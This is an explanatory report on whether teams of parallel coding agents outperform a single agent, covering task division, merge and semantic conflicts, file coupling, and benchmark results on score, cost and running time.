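# Parallel coding agents: when more agents help on a software project, and how file coupling predicts it

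## What parallel coding agents are and what they share

A coding agent is a language model that reads, edits and runs code in a loop until it declares a task done. Products such as OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code let one agent start others, so that several work on the same software project at once. Experiments have given conflicting results on whether a team of agents writes a better program than a single agent, or finishes the same program sooner, and whether the difference is worth the team's cost. Geng and Neubig (2026), in *Effective Strategies for Asynchronous Software Engineering Agents*, found that a team scored higher than one agent with every model they tried. Lyu, Yin and Zhang (2026), in *When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding?*, found only a small gain on randomly drawn tasks, at several times the cost.

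### How a team works on one project

In most systems, a manager agent divides the task into sub-tasks, assigns one to each worker agent, and integrates the results. A sub-task is usually a set of files or functions. Papers also call the manager the main agent, leader or orchestrator, and a worker an engineer or subagent.

In Codex, the manager starts a worker with a message that describes the worker's job. The worker edits the same files as the other agents but keeps its own conversation, and it reports back when it finishes. *When Sub-Agents Work in Parallel* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that the manager in Claude Code writes a script that runs workers in stages, while the manager in Kimi Code launches a batch of workers from one template and waits for all of them. In all three products, the workers share the project, but they share what they have read, tried or decided only when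 a message or file records it.

Two workers who edit the same files at once can overwrite each other's unfinished changes. Human programmers have long used version control to avoid this, and some agent systems use the same tools. Git, the standard program, stores a project's files and a history of saved changes, called commits, in a repository. Each worker can edit and test in its own worktree, a separate working copy of the repository, and commit the result. The manager then merges that commit, using git to combine it with everyone else's work in one main version. If two workers have changed the same lines, git cannot combine them and reports a merge conflict, which an agent or a person must resolve. Geng and Neubig's system works this way, and its workers also run the project's test suite, a collection of small programs that each run a piece of the code and check the result.

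Even when each worker has its own worktree and its tests pass, the merged program can fail. Suppose a project has a file `storage.py` with a function `load(path)`, which reads a file of sales figures. To add support for foreign sales, one worker changes the function to `load(path, currency)`, so every caller must now supply a currency. It updates all the calls in its worktree, and the tests pass. Meanwhile, a second worker writes a new file, `report.py`, which calls `load("sales.csv")`. The tests pass there too, because `load` still takes one argument in the second worktree. Git merges the two workers' commits without a conflict because they edited different files, but the merged program fails the first time a user asks for a report.

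The first worker changed the function's signature, meaning its name and the inputs it takes. Signatures are part of the shared interface, which is the names, signatures, data formats and behaviour through which one file uses another. A semantic conflict occurs when edits merge cleanly but together break the program. Only a test that produces a report from the merged code would reveal the conflict here. Other semantic conflicts are harder to notice. If the first worker had kept the signature but made `load` return cents instead of whole euros, the program would have run normally and printed the wrong totals.

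File coupling is the degree to which correct work on one sub-task depends on files that another sub-task reads or changes. UT Austin's lecture slides *Parallel subagents* give a yes-or-no version, in which two sub-tasks are independent if neither writes a file that the other reads or writes. The two workers' sub-tasks above are not independent, because one worker writes `storage.py` and the other reads it. Developers often draw such relations as a dependency graph, with files as nodes and an arrow from each file to every file it relies on. Here an arrow would run from `report.py` to `storage.py`.

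### Three uses of many agents

People use several agents on one task in quite different ways, and results from one do not carry over to another.

Several agents can each attempt the whole task independently, and the user keeps the best attempt. The attempts don't have to be integrated, but there must be a way to tell which is best. Lyu and colleagues give mathematics problems and the search for security flaws as examples of tasks whose answers are easy to check.

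Agents can also play specialist roles in sequence, as people do in a software company. *Towards Realistic Project-Level Code Generation via Multi-Agent Collaboration and Semantic Architecture Modeling* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes two early systems of this type. MetaGPT gives its agents different roles and fixed operating procedures, while ChatDev's agents design, code and test by talking to each other. Because each role waits for the one before it, adding agents does little to speed up the work. *When Parallelism Pays Off* (Yang, Nie and colleagues, 2026) observes that running time in such systems grows with the complexity of the task, however many agents are available.

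Finally, workers can build different parts of one project at the same time. This report is about that arrangement, the only one that produces the problem with `load`. Li, Li and colleagues describe a run in which Kimi Code had 40 minutes to rebuild seqtk, a command-line tool for biological sequences. The manager first wrote the common code: a file reader, a dispatcher that passes each command to the right function, and a build script. After 17.5 minutes it assigned 22 commands to 20 workers, which all started within 11 seconds, and waited for the whole batch to finish. The commands divided well among the workers, but the plan left no time to put them together. Two workers reported back in time, the deadline cut off the other 18, and the manager never tested the combined program, which passed 92 of 440 tests.

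Real teams often mix these uses. Li and colleagues found that workers helped when they did complementary parts, explored alternative solutions, or checked the manager's code. So a team may outscore a single agent for reasons other than the division of labour.

### Two older reasons for doubt

Doubts about adding workers to a software project long predate language models. In *The Mythical Man-Month*, Brooks (1975) argued that people and months are interchangeable only when workers can divide a task without communicating, as in reaping wheat. Programming requires communication, and Brooks split the added burden into training and coordination. Training grows in proportion to the number of workers, because each one must learn the project. Coordination grows faster when each worker's part must be coordinated separately with every other worker's part, because N workers form N(N−1)/2 pairs. That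 is 1 pair for two workers, 6 for four and 28 for eight.

Brooks illustrated the time lost to training with a job of twelve person-months that three people should finish in four months. The first quarter of the work takes two months instead of one, so the manager adds two people. One of the original three spends a month training them, which uses three unplanned person-months, and the work has to be divided again. The project finishes as late as if nobody had joined.

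The other doubt comes from computer hardware. Amdahl (1967), in *Validity of the Single Processor Approach to Achieving Large Scale Computing Capabilities*, argued that the part of a job that must run in order limits what extra processors can do. If s is that serial share and the rest divides perfectly among N processors, the job runs faster by a factor of

1 / (s + (1 − s)/N).

As N grows, this approaches but never exceeds 1/s. HPCwire's *Compilers and More* (2015) reports that Amdahl put the serial share of instructions in programs of the time at about 40 percent. He thought better programming might halve that share but was unlikely to cut it to a third of its size, so he expected a limit of between five and seven.

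| Workers | Pairs to coordinate | Speed-up if 20% is serial | Speed-up if 50% is serial |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1.67 | 1.33 |
| 4 | 6 | 2.50 | 1.60 |
| 8 | 28 | 3.33 | 1.78 |
| 16 | 120 | 4.00 | 1.88 |
| No limit | – | 5.00 | 2.00 |

Both arguments apply only partly to agents. Brooks was counting people who all have to talk to one another, which for eight people means 28 lines of communication. Eight workers who report only to a manager need eight. But two workers who use the same function must still have the same understanding of it, whether they settle that directly, through the manager or by reading a file. The amount of coordination needed therefore probably depends on the number of coupled pairs, which for eight workers could be anywhere from 0 to 28 depending on how the manager divides the project. Training a new worker takes minutes instead of the month in Brooks's example, because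 the worker only has to read the relevant files. However, every worker starts with an empty conversation, so the user pays for each one to read the project again.

Amdahl's formula fits the seqtk run in one respect, since no number of workers could have shortened the 17.5 minutes that the manager spent alone. The critical path, the longest chain of work that must happen in order, sets the shortest finishing time for agents as it does for processors. But the formula treats the serial share as fixed, while dividing the work better among agents can change it. The UT Austin slides describe an Anthropic experiment in which sixteen agents wrote a compiler, a program that turns source code into something a computer can run. When the agents tried to compile the Linux operating system, all sixteen hit the same first bug, so having sixteen did not help. The fix was to compile most of Linux with GCC,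 an established compiler, and only selected files with the new one. Different agents then hit different bugs and could work on them separately.

Amdahl's law also assumes that the total amount of work and its result stay the same however many processors share it. With agents, both can change. A team does extra work because it reads the same files several times and has to repair its own conflicts. But an agent with a short conversation about one part of the program may write better code than one many hours into a long conversation. The law also covers only time, so it can't be used to predict whether the finished program works.

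### The benchmarks

Most of the evidence comes from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks scored automatically. What the agent can see while it works matters a good deal.

*Commit0* (Zhao, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) is a benchmark built from 54 Python libraries with their working code removed. The agent receives the specification, the emptied repository and the unit tests, which it can run any number of times. Its score is the share of those tests that pass. Commit0-Lite is a subset of 16 libraries with fewer functions to write.

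*PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) tests whether agents can reproduce 20 machine-learning papers without the original code, and grades each attempt against a detailed rubric that the agent never sees. In the cheaper Code-Dev version, a language model judges whether each required piece of the agent's code looks correct, but nobody runs the code. Code-Dev scores correlate only weakly with full PaperBench scores (0.48 for the model o1), so a gain on Code-Dev is weaker evidence of working software than a gain in tests passed.

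Li, Wu and colleagues (2024) introduced DevEval in *Prompting Large Language Models to Tackle the Full Software Development Lifecycle*. The agent gets a requirements document, diagrams of the program's structure and a planned file layout, and its code is scored with unit and acceptance tests. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues built CodeProjectEval, which also supplies design documents and scores by test cases. Its 18 Python projects are larger, averaging 12.7 files and about 2,389 lines. Yang and colleagues use all 18, along with DevEval's ten Python projects, and hide the tests from the agents. The DevEval projects average about three files, so a manager has little work to divide.

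*NL2Repo-Bench* (2025), or NL2Repo, has 104 tasks. In each, the agent gets one requirements document and an empty workspace and must write an installable Python library. The score comes from running the original project's tests on that library. In *ProgramBench* (Yang, Lieret and colleagues, 2026), the agent instead gets a finished program that it can run but not read, plus the documentation, and must write source code that behaves the same way. The 200 programs range from small command-line tools to the database SQLite, and the score is either the share of programs that pass every test or the share of tests passed. Both benchmarks hide their tests, so the agent must decide when it has finished, though on ProgramBench it can compare its output with the original program's.

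*LoopsBench* (Li, Fang et al., 2026) turns 112 long projects into dependency graphs of separately testable units. The agent sees the requirements for every unit and can read the attached tests, but it must work out a sensible order itself. A unit's tests begin to count once everything it depends on passes, and they keep counting afterwards, so the scoring catches later edits that break earlier work. The 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified are much smaller. Each gives the agent an existing repository and a description of one issue, and tests check the fix. According to the LoopsBench comparison, a typical solution is 33 lines in the original SWE-bench and 37,296 in LoopsBench. If parallel work helps only where there is enough to divide, it should help least on SWE-bench Verified.

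Most of these benchmarks report a pass rate, the share of tests passed, which can be averaged in two ways. A macro pass rate gives every repository equal weight, whereas a weighted pass rate pools all the tests. The choice can change the result on Commit0-Lite, because one library, babel, has 5,663 of the roughly 10,400 tests. Scores also vary between runs of the same setup on the same task, which this report calls rerun variation. Yang and colleagues ran a single agent three times on the CodeProjectEval library pyjwt, and it passed an average of 79 of 294 tests, with a standard deviation of 47. If a team of agents had passed 20 more tests than that in one run, it would have been very little evidence that the team was better.

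The models have also improved quickly. In December 2025 the best agents in *NL2Repo-Bench* passed around 40 percent of the tests. *From Repositories to Training Environments* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5 scored 75.3 on the same benchmark and 96.0 on SWE-bench Verified. Some comparisons between one agent and several used much weaker models, such as GPT-5 mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5, so a team's advantage in those comparisons may not hold against a single agent using a newer model.

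## One agent against several: score, time and cost

### What a fair comparison needs

A team of agents uses more compute than a single agent, so a higher score doesn't by itself show that dividing the work helped. A fair comparison gives both sides the same model, tasks, tools and instructions, and lets only one side start worker agents. The instructions are easy to overlook. *Scaling Inference-Time Compute with Teams of Coding Agents* (Samway, D'souza and colleagues, 2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on all 200 ProgramBench tasks. A single agent scored 52.1 out of 100 with minimal instructions, and 57.7 when the prompt told it to plan, implement and verify. A team with matching instructions scored 63.1. The prompt alone accounts for about half of the team's 11-point lead over the minimally prompted agent.

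Researchers should also compare scores at equal time and at equal cost. Lyu and colleagues saved a copy of the agents' files every five minutes, ran the hidden tests on each copy, and priced every request to a model, so they could look up each setup's score after 20 minutes or after $3. The comparison at equal time matters to someone who is waiting for the program, while the one at equal cost shows whether a single agent would have scored higher for the same money. This method still favours the team at large budgets, because a single agent usually stops long before it has spent as much as a team. Its score then stays flat, although the user could have asked it to continue or paid for a second attempt.

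Each setup also has to run more than once because its score varies between runs. In Lyu and colleagues' study, two runs of the same setup on the same ProgramBench task differed by about 7 points on average, which implies a standard deviation of about 6 points for one run if the variation is roughly normal. With 30 tasks and two runs of each setup per task, the difference between two setups' average scores has a standard error of about 1.1 points. An experiment of that size would probably detect a gain of 4 points, but could not distinguish a gain of 1 point from chance. The choice of tasks adds further uncertainty.

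### A small gain at several times the cost

Lyu and colleagues randomly drew 30 tasks each from NL2Repo and ProgramBench, ten at each difficulty level. Codex did every task both with a single agent and with a team. For the team runs, an extra sentence in the prompt allowed the manager agent to delegate to up to 20 workers at once. The manager decided how many to start and how to divide the work. Runs ended when the agent declared the task done, or after four hours. Managers delegated in every GPT-5.6 Sol team run, starting a median of 7 to 10 workers.

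| Benchmark and model | Score, one agent | Score, team | Cost per task | Minutes per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NL2Repo, GPT-5.6 Sol | 67.7 | 70.6 | $3.02 → $11.56 | 26.6 → 19.3 |
| ProgramBench, GPT-5.6 Sol | 76.2 | 77.4 | $5.69 → $18.32 | 39.3 → 40.2 |
| ProgramBench, GPT-6 Sol | 69.5 | 71.0 | $1.77 → $5.52 | 18.0 → 24.0 |
| ProgramBench, GPT-6.1 Sol | 79.5 | 84.2 | $5.50 → $14.30 | 60.8 → 52.4 |

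The team scored higher in all four comparisons, but not by much. With GPT-5.6 Sol on ProgramBench, the gain of 1.2 points is about one standard error, and repeating the comparison changed which setup scored higher on 10 of the 30 programs. The gain of 4.7 points with GPT-6.1 Sol is larger, but 2.5 of those points came from one program, hush, where the single agent passed 13.0 percent of the tests and the team passed 87.7 percent. The median program gained 1.5 points.

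The team cost 2.6 to 3.8 times as much as the single agent to achieve these gains. At equal cost, it did not outscore the single agent on either benchmark, and with GPT-5.6 Sol it went ahead only after spending about four times the single agent's average total. A team incurs the cost of several agents before it has a program that runs. After $3 on ProgramBench, the single GPT-5.6 Sol agent had reached 67.6, while the team was still at zero. Switching the workers to GPT-5.6 Luna, whose tokens cost about a twentieth as much, cut the team's cost on ProgramBench to $6.08 but also lowered its score to 74.0, below the single agent's.

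The team was much quicker on NL2Repo, where it had passed 47.2 percent of the tests after five minutes, against 16.9 percent for the single agent. Each NL2Repo test imports a module and calls its functions, so a finished module earns points while others are still missing. ProgramBench tests run the whole program, so none can pass until an agent has written the file that connects the modules. Teams wrote that file after a median of 11.6 minutes and single agents after 9.0, and their scores were level after 20 minutes. A team is therefore more likely to save time if the user can use the finished parts before the whole project is ready.

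A smaller replication used Claude Code with Opus 5.5 on ten random tasks from each benchmark, with one run per setup. On ProgramBench, the team scored 95.5 and the single agent 90.7, but the team cost 3.1 times as much. The manager started 4 to 13 workers on four of the programs. The team led by 12.6 to 18.6 points on three of those, and both setups scored above 99 on the fourth. On the other six programs, the manager started at most two workers, and the scores stayed within 2 points. The average gain therefore came from a few programs, and the manager had mostly delegated where it helped. On NL2Repo, the team scored 90.5 and the single agent 94.4, because in one task the team left out helper code that the tests import.

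### Small tasks and large ones

The tasks in NL2Repo and ProgramBench involve writing a whole program. To see whether workers also help with smaller jobs, Li and colleagues tested 354 tasks of very different sizes. They ran each task once with workers enabled and once with them disabled in Codex (GPT-5.4), Claude Code (Opus 5) and Kimi Code (Kimi K3), for a total of 2,124 runs. The model, prompt, environment and time limit were the same in both modes. The sample included 100 small repairs from SWE-bench Verified, 28 long projects from LoopsBench, and 150 tasks from RepoZero, where the agent rewrites Python packages in JavaScript, or C code in Rust.

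Claude Code solved 83 percent of the SWE-bench Verified tasks alone and 59 percent with workers. On LoopsBench, it did better with workers, solving 21.4 percent of the tasks compared with 7.1 percent alone. The evidence that workers lowered the score on SWE-bench Verified is much stronger than the evidence that they raised it on LoopsBench. On SWE-bench Verified, Claude Code solved 29 tasks only when working alone and 5 only with workers. On LoopsBench, it solved two tasks alone, and with workers it solved the same two plus four more. Even if workers made no difference, four tasks that only one setup solved would all favor the same setup one time in eight.

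Codex solved 71 percent of the SWE-bench Verified tasks in both modes, but each mode solved nine tasks that the other missed. Each mode was run only once, so variation between runs could explain most of these eighteen differences. When Li and colleagues pooled all five benchmarks, the declines for Claude Code and Kimi Code were statistically significant, but the small gain for Codex was not.

The share of tests passed also gives credit for unfinished work. This table shows the team's share minus the single agent's, in percentage points, with the four larger benchmarks in order of average implementation size.

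| Benchmark | Codex | Claude Code | Kimi Code | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | −0.6 | −11.9 | −15.3 | −9.3 |
| RepoZero | −0.3 | −23.4 | −1.2 | −8.3 |
| NL2Repo | +2.6 | +3.8 | −6.6 | 0.0 |
| ProgramBench | +4.8 | −1.3 | +0.2 | +1.2 |
| LoopsBench | +6.0 | +2.9 | +4.1 | +4.3 |

Li and colleagues concluded that teams have a larger advantage on larger implementations. The average difference rises steadily from −8.29 points on RepoZero to +4.31 on LoopsBench, but Claude Code's poor result on RepoZero accounts for much of that rise. Codex's results are better evidence because the difference rises from each benchmark to the next, with no extreme values. But the benchmarks also differ in ways other than size. For example, LoopsBench lets the agent read the tests, while NL2Repo and ProgramBench hide them. The trend fits the idea that workers need enough work to divide, but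 four benchmarks are too few to separate the effect of size from that of their other differences.

The ProgramBench row depends almost entirely on Codex. Claude Code scored 0.5 percent with workers and 1.8 percent without, and Kimi Code scored 1.7 percent with workers and 1.5 percent without. These runs had a limit of 40 minutes, and on average both products used nearly all of it. A program that doesn't build by the deadline scores zero. On tailspin, a tool that highlights log files, Kimi Code had 17 workers investigate the original program and ran out of time while the manager was still planning the code. Claude Code's team ended with a version that did not compile. The averages are so low that one run can change them a great deal. The seqtk run described earlier, which passed 92 of 440 tests, accounts for about a quarter of Kimi Code's 1.7 percent.

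The low scores therefore mostly show that few runs had a working program after 40 minutes. They are little evidence of whether a team would eventually write a better program. In Lyu and colleagues' study, which allowed four hours, a single GPT-6.1 Sol agent worked for an hour on average before it stopped.

Workers rarely saved time in Li and colleagues' experiment. Adding them increased average running time in 14 of the 15 combinations of product and benchmark. The exception was Kimi Code on ProgramBench, where both the single agent and the team ran into the deadline. Teams used between 1.41 and 3.31 times as many tokens as a single agent, depending on the product. Codex was the only product that solved more tasks with workers, but it used 24.1 million tokens per solved task, compared with 7.7 million for its single agent. Of the 366 cases that a product solved both with and without workers,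 the team finished first in 102, and in 46 of those it saved at least a fifth of the time.

### Systems built for teamwork

Codex, Claude Code and Kimi Code leave most decisions about delegation to the manager. Researchers have built systems with stricter rules and reported larger gains. Geng and Neubig built CAID, a worktree system whose manager must work out which files depend on which before it assigns any work. They reported gains of 25.6 points on PaperBench and 14.7 on Commit0-Lite.

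*Multi-agent Collaboration with State Management* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compares the researchers' own system, STORM, with a worktree design modelled on CAID. In STORM, all workers edit the same copy of the project, and the system rejects a worker's edit if another worker has changed a file since the first worker read it. Both research groups used two workers on PaperBench and up to four on Commit0-Lite. The table gives each single agent's score followed by the team's. Liu and colleagues reported both a macro and a weighted pass rate for Commit0-Lite.

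| Team design | Model | PaperBench | Commit0-Lite | Commit0-Lite, weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAID | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 57.2 → 63.3 | 53.1 → 59.1 | – |
| CAID | MiniMax 2.5 | 10.5 → 36.1 | 42.3 → 57.0 | – |
| CAID | GLM 4.7 | 38.0 → 45.4 | 42.9 → 46.5 | – |
| Worktrees | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 68.7 → 72.7 | 66.4 → 63.8 | 20.7 → 24.6 |
| Worktrees | Qwen 3.6 Plus | 47.7 → 51.6 | 75.3 → 57.4 | 34.0 → 16.7 |
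| Worktrees | DeepSeek V4 Pro | 62.9 → 55.8 | 65.2 → 44.0 | 26.8 → 18.5 |
| STORM | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 68.7 → 74.1 | 66.4 → 82.5 | 20.7 → 46.2 |
| STORM | Qwen 3.6 Plus | 47.7 → 55.0 | 75.3 → 70.5 | 34.0 → 61.4 |
| STORM | DeepSeek V4 Pro | 62.9 → 66.5 | 65.2 → 63.2 | 26.8 → 32.3 |

Both of CAID's advertised gains come from MiniMax 2.5, which had the weakest single agent on each benchmark. Alone, it nearly matched GLM 4.7 on Commit0-Lite but got barely a quarter of GLM's score on PaperBench, so something specific may have gone wrong in its PaperBench runs. Claude Sonnet 4.5, the strongest of the three models alone, gained about 6 points on each benchmark. Geng and Neubig did not compare scores at equal cost. The agent teams cost 1.7 to 4.3 times as much as a single agent and took longer in all six comparisons. Geng and Neubig acknowledge that the teams cost more and did not really save time.

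They tested whether a single agent would catch up if it could take more steps. Doubling its limit from 100 to 200 steps changed the scores little, and lowered Sonnet's on PaperBench. But a higher limit doesn't help an agent that stops before reaching it. On Commit0-Lite, the single Sonnet agent took 84.5 steps on average under the lower limit, while the team took 313. The test doesn't show what a single agent would have scored if told to keep working.

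The worktree design did worse when Liu and colleagues ran it. On Commit0-Lite, it scored slightly below a single agent with Sonnet 4.6, and about 18 and 21 points below with the other two models. One possible reason is that the single agent had improved. Sonnet 4.6 alone scored 66.4, more than CAID had reached with Sonnet 4.5 and four workers. It also matters that Liu and colleagues were running the design as a rival to their own system. Commit0-Lite has only 16 libraries, so a few of them can decide the result. A library that goes from 0 to 82 percent, as marshmallow did under STORM, moves the average by five points.

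STORM had the highest weighted score of the three setups with every model, but its macro score was higher than the single agent's only with Sonnet. The gains came mainly from large libraries, which count most in the weighted score. With up to four workers, STORM passed 20.2 percent of the tests for babel, the largest library, which contributed 11 points to its weighted score but only 1.3 to its macro score. The weighted score would matter more to a user with one large project than to someone with many small ones.

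For the 16 libraries, a single agent cost about $66 and took six and a half hours, while STORM with Sonnet cost about $290 and took thirteen hours. Liu and colleagues reported cost and time per point of weighted score, so these totals are their figures multiplied by the scores. STORM took less time per point than the single agent.

Their highest figures, 87.6 on Commit0-Lite and 78.2 on PaperBench, come from combining a single-agent run with a STORM run. On Commit0-Lite, the combined score counts a test as passed if either run passed it, so there may be no single program that scores 87.6. A fair comparison would combine two single-agent runs in the same way, which the researchers did not do.

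### Easy programs or hard ones?

Samway and colleagues used a larger sample than anyone else, running each of their main setups three times on all 200 ProgramBench programs. The standard deviation of the average score between runs was at most 1.4 points. Their system let a manager start up to five workers in a shared workspace. Depending on the setup, workers could help throughout, only explore the original program and plan, or only write code. These results are for a GPT-5.6 Sol manager, which waited for its workers to report in all but one of the teams.

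| Setup | Score | Cost per task | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent, minimal prompt | 52.1 | $0.24 | 1.9 |
| One agent, told to plan, implement and verify | 57.7 | $0.38 | 2.5 |
| Team, minimal prompt | 61.8 | $1.28 | 6.5 |
| Team, minimal prompt, manager works meanwhile | 55.9 | $0.91 | 2.6 |
| Team, workers help throughout | 63.1 | $2.29 | 9.5 |
| Team, workers only plan | 63.4 | $1.12 | 4.7 |
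| Team, workers only write code | 59.6 | $0.78 | 4.3 |
| Team, GPT-5.6 Luna workers only plan | 60.1 | $0.40 | 3.7 |
| Team, GPT-5.6 Luna workers only write code | 56.4 | $0.43 | 3.5 |

Most of these teams scored clearly higher than either single agent. In the weakest GPT-5.6 Sol team, the manager kept working while its workers ran, and it sometimes used partial results or declared the task done before they had finished. That team scored lower than a well-prompted single agent that cost less than half as much.

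The team with cheap planners is an exception to Lyu and colleagues' finding that teams do not outscore single agents at equal cost. Its Luna workers ran the original program, recorded what it did and reported to the manager, which wrote the code. This team scored 60.1 for $0.40, against the single agent's 57.7 for $0.38. When Luna workers wrote code instead, the team scored lower than the single agent. This may explain why cheap workers were not worth their cost in Lyu and colleagues' experiment, where the manager could give them any part of the job.

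On ProgramBench, dividing up the writing of code, where file coupling matters most, helped much less than dividing up the exploration. Dividing up the writing added 1.9 points when the workers ran GPT-5.6 Sol, while planning added 5.7. But ProgramBench is unusual in making the agent discover what the program should do. On Commit0-Lite, which gives the agent the file layout and function names, Samway and colleagues found that workers were most useful for writing code. They gave that result less weight because the benchmark has few tasks and the models nearly solve it.

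Other models did not always benefit from workers. Claude Haiku 4.5 delegated readily but scored up to 4 points lower when it did, and Claude Opus 4.7 rarely delegated unless told to. On a subset of 30 programs, Opus 4.8 gained 5.9 points at 2.3 times the cost.

Two studies differ on which programs benefit most from several agents. Samway and colleagues found that the gain was generally largest on easy programs and shrank as difficulty rose, except when workers only wrote code. In Lyu and colleagues' random sample, hard ProgramBench programs gained more than the rest with every model. The median gains for hard programs and the rest were 2.0 and 1.7 points with GPT-5.6 Sol, 5.6 and 0.6 with GPT-6 Sol, and 8.4 and 1.0 with GPT-6.1 Sol. On NL2Repo, however, hard tasks gained less than the others.

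The most likely explanation is how much work the single agent had already done. Samway and colleagues set the models to medium reasoning effort, and their single agents stopped after about two minutes and 20 actions. Lyu and colleagues used a much higher setting, and their single agent took 39 minutes and cost $5.69 per program at the same token prices. It scored 76.2, higher than any of Samway and colleagues' teams, even though a third of its programs were hard. An agent that stops after two minutes probably leaves mistakes in easy programs, and a few workers can find them quickly. After 39 minutes, most of the remaining room for improvement is probably in the hard programs. Team size is a less likely cause, because raising the limit from five workers to twenty did not improve Samway and colleagues' scores.

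Nobody has yet tested this by running one agent and a team at both levels of effort on the same programs. Lyu and colleagues' result for hard programs is also uncertain, because the median gains above, which rise with each newer model, come from only ten programs. When the researchers added six more hard programs, the average gain instead fell with each newer model, from 8.8 to 6.0 to 2.8 points.

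## What happens as the number of agents grows

Two experiments varied the number of workers on Commit0-Lite, and their results seem to conflict. With CAID, Geng and Neubig's system, the average score rose when the team grew from two workers to four, then fell at eight. With STORM, Liu and colleagues' system, the average score rose from two workers to four and again from four to eight.

### Two curves on the same sixteen libraries

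Geng and Neubig give two reasons why scores fall with eight workers. A project has a limited number of parts that agents can build independently, so a manager with too many workers divides the work too finely. The manager also has to track which workers are waiting for which files, and its mistakes do more damage in a larger team. On the library simpy, the score fell from 92.1 with four workers to 44.3 with eight, after the manager gave several workers functions in the same file. On PaperBench, where the manager must work out the program's structure from a research paper, using more than two workers barely raised the score, while cost and running time kept growing.

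Liu and colleagues set a maximum of two, four or eight workers and let the manager use fewer. With a limit of eight, the manager used 6.4 workers on average. All the runs below used Claude Sonnet 4.6, and the first row shows the single agent for comparison.

| Most workers allowed | Macro score | Weighted score | Libraries with at least 99% of tests passed | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 66.4 | 20.7 | 8 | $66 |
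| 2 | 71.3 | 38.2 | 7 | $199 |
| 4 | 83.3 | 46.4 | 8 | $292 |
| 8 | 87.1 | 69.7 | 10 | $429 |

Larger teams scored higher but did not finish sooner. The 16 libraries took about 13 hours at every limit on team size. The single agent brought as many libraries to 99 percent as the team of up to four.

Liu and colleagues calculate that each point of weighted score cost $5 to $6 at every limit, and they conclude that returns do not diminish at this scale. Measured by macro score, however, returns do diminish. Raising the limit from two to four cost $93 and added 12.0 points, or about $8 per point. Raising it from four to eight cost $137 and added 3.8 points, or $36 per point.

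A few libraries account for nearly all of these gains. Between two and four workers, imapclient rose from 16.5 to 89.1 percent, cookiecutter from 40.9 to 98.6, and jinja from 0 to 47.7. Together they contributed 11.1 of the 12.0 points gained. Between four and eight workers, babel rose from 20.2 to 57.5 percent and jinja from 47.7 to 66.5, and together they contributed 3.5 of the 3.8 points. Because babel has more than half of all the tests, it contributed about 20 of the 23.3 points the weighted score gained at that step.

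The babel result is weak evidence for larger teams, because Sonnet's run with up to four workers seems to have stopped early. It took 28 minutes and cost $7.90, although babel is the largest library and the average library cost $18. With Qwen 3.6 Plus, a team of up to four spent $30 on babel and passed 74.2 percent of its tests, compared with 57.5 percent for Sonnet's team of up to eight. So four workers can be enough for babel. If Sonnet's smaller team had also reached 57.5 percent, the weighted score would have risen by about 3 points at the last step instead of 23.3.

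### Why the curves differ

Both scores rose from two workers to four, so the results differ only from four to eight. Liu and colleagues attribute the difference to how workers combine their edits. As a team grows, each worker gets a smaller part of the project, and more of the parts depend on one another. CAID's workers edit separate worktrees, so incompatible changes stay hidden until the manager merges them. STORM rejects an outdated edit immediately, when the worker can still redo it with little work.

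In the recorded runs, larger teams wasted more work. With a limit of four workers, runs averaged 6.0 submissions, and the system accepted 81 percent of them. With a limit of eight, runs averaged 10.25 submissions, and the system accepted 67 percent. Accepted submissions therefore rose from about 4.9 to 6.9 per run, while rejected ones tripled from about 1.1 to 3.4.

Nobody has tested this explanation directly, which would require running both designs with the same model at all three sizes. Liu and colleagues published scores for the worktree design only with four workers. CAID's curve comes from Claude Sonnet 4.5 and STORM's from Sonnet 4.6, and a better model may be able to manage more workers. The managers' jobs also differ, because STORM's manager reviews each worker's changes and runs the tests, whereas CAID's workers check their own code. When Geng and Neubig had CAID's manager review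 every round, the score on eight of the libraries rose from 55.1 to 60.2, but the runs took 64 percent longer.

Some of the disagreement may also be chance, because neither paper reports repeated runs at each size. In two CAID runs on the library minitorch, the manager assigned different files, and the agents passed 8.7 percent of the tests in one run and 34.3 percent in the other. In the pyjwt runs described earlier, the standard deviation was 16 percentage points. If every library varied that much, the difference between two averages over 16 libraries would have a standard error of nearly 6 points. The true figure is probably lower, because agents pass every test in some small libraries in every run. Still, STORM's last macro gain of 3.8 points could easily be chance, while the earlier gain of 12.0 probably isn't. The drop on simpy alone lowers CAID's average by 3 points.

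### More workers or more compute?

In both experiments, a larger team also had more compute. Each worker could take up to 80 steps in each of two rounds, and the manager could take 50. A team of two could therefore take up to 370 steps, a team of four 690 and a team of eight 1,330, compared with 100 for the single agent. Teams don't use all of these steps, but the extra ones could raise the score even if the workers gained nothing from working at the same time.

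Geng and Neubig reply with the test described earlier, in which doubling a single agent's limit to 200 steps barely changed its score. That test shows little about PaperBench, because each of the three models had reached the 100-step limit on only 2 of the 20 papers. Geng and Neubig also point out that making agents work until a time limit did not reliably raise their scores in the original PaperBench study.

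The test is stronger on Commit0-Lite, where Sonnet 4.5 reached the step limit on 8 of the 16 libraries, MiniMax 2.5 on 4 and GLM 4.7 on 12. Another 100 steps still helped GLM little, but its new limit of 200 was below the 278 steps that its teams of four took on average. Workers in a team may also benefit from their shorter conversations. A stricter test would give one worker the same sub-tasks in turn, with a new conversation and 80 steps for each. If that worker matched the team's score, the team's only advantage would be speed.

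Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, instead kept the total budget equal, so each agent in a larger team could take fewer steps. They compared a single agent with four kinds of team on six benchmarks, in 260 combinations of model, benchmark and design. Their most striking results come from outside software development. They were a gain of 81 percent in financial analysis and a loss of 70 percent in crafting objects in Minecraft, where teams divided jobs that a single agent could do in a few steps.

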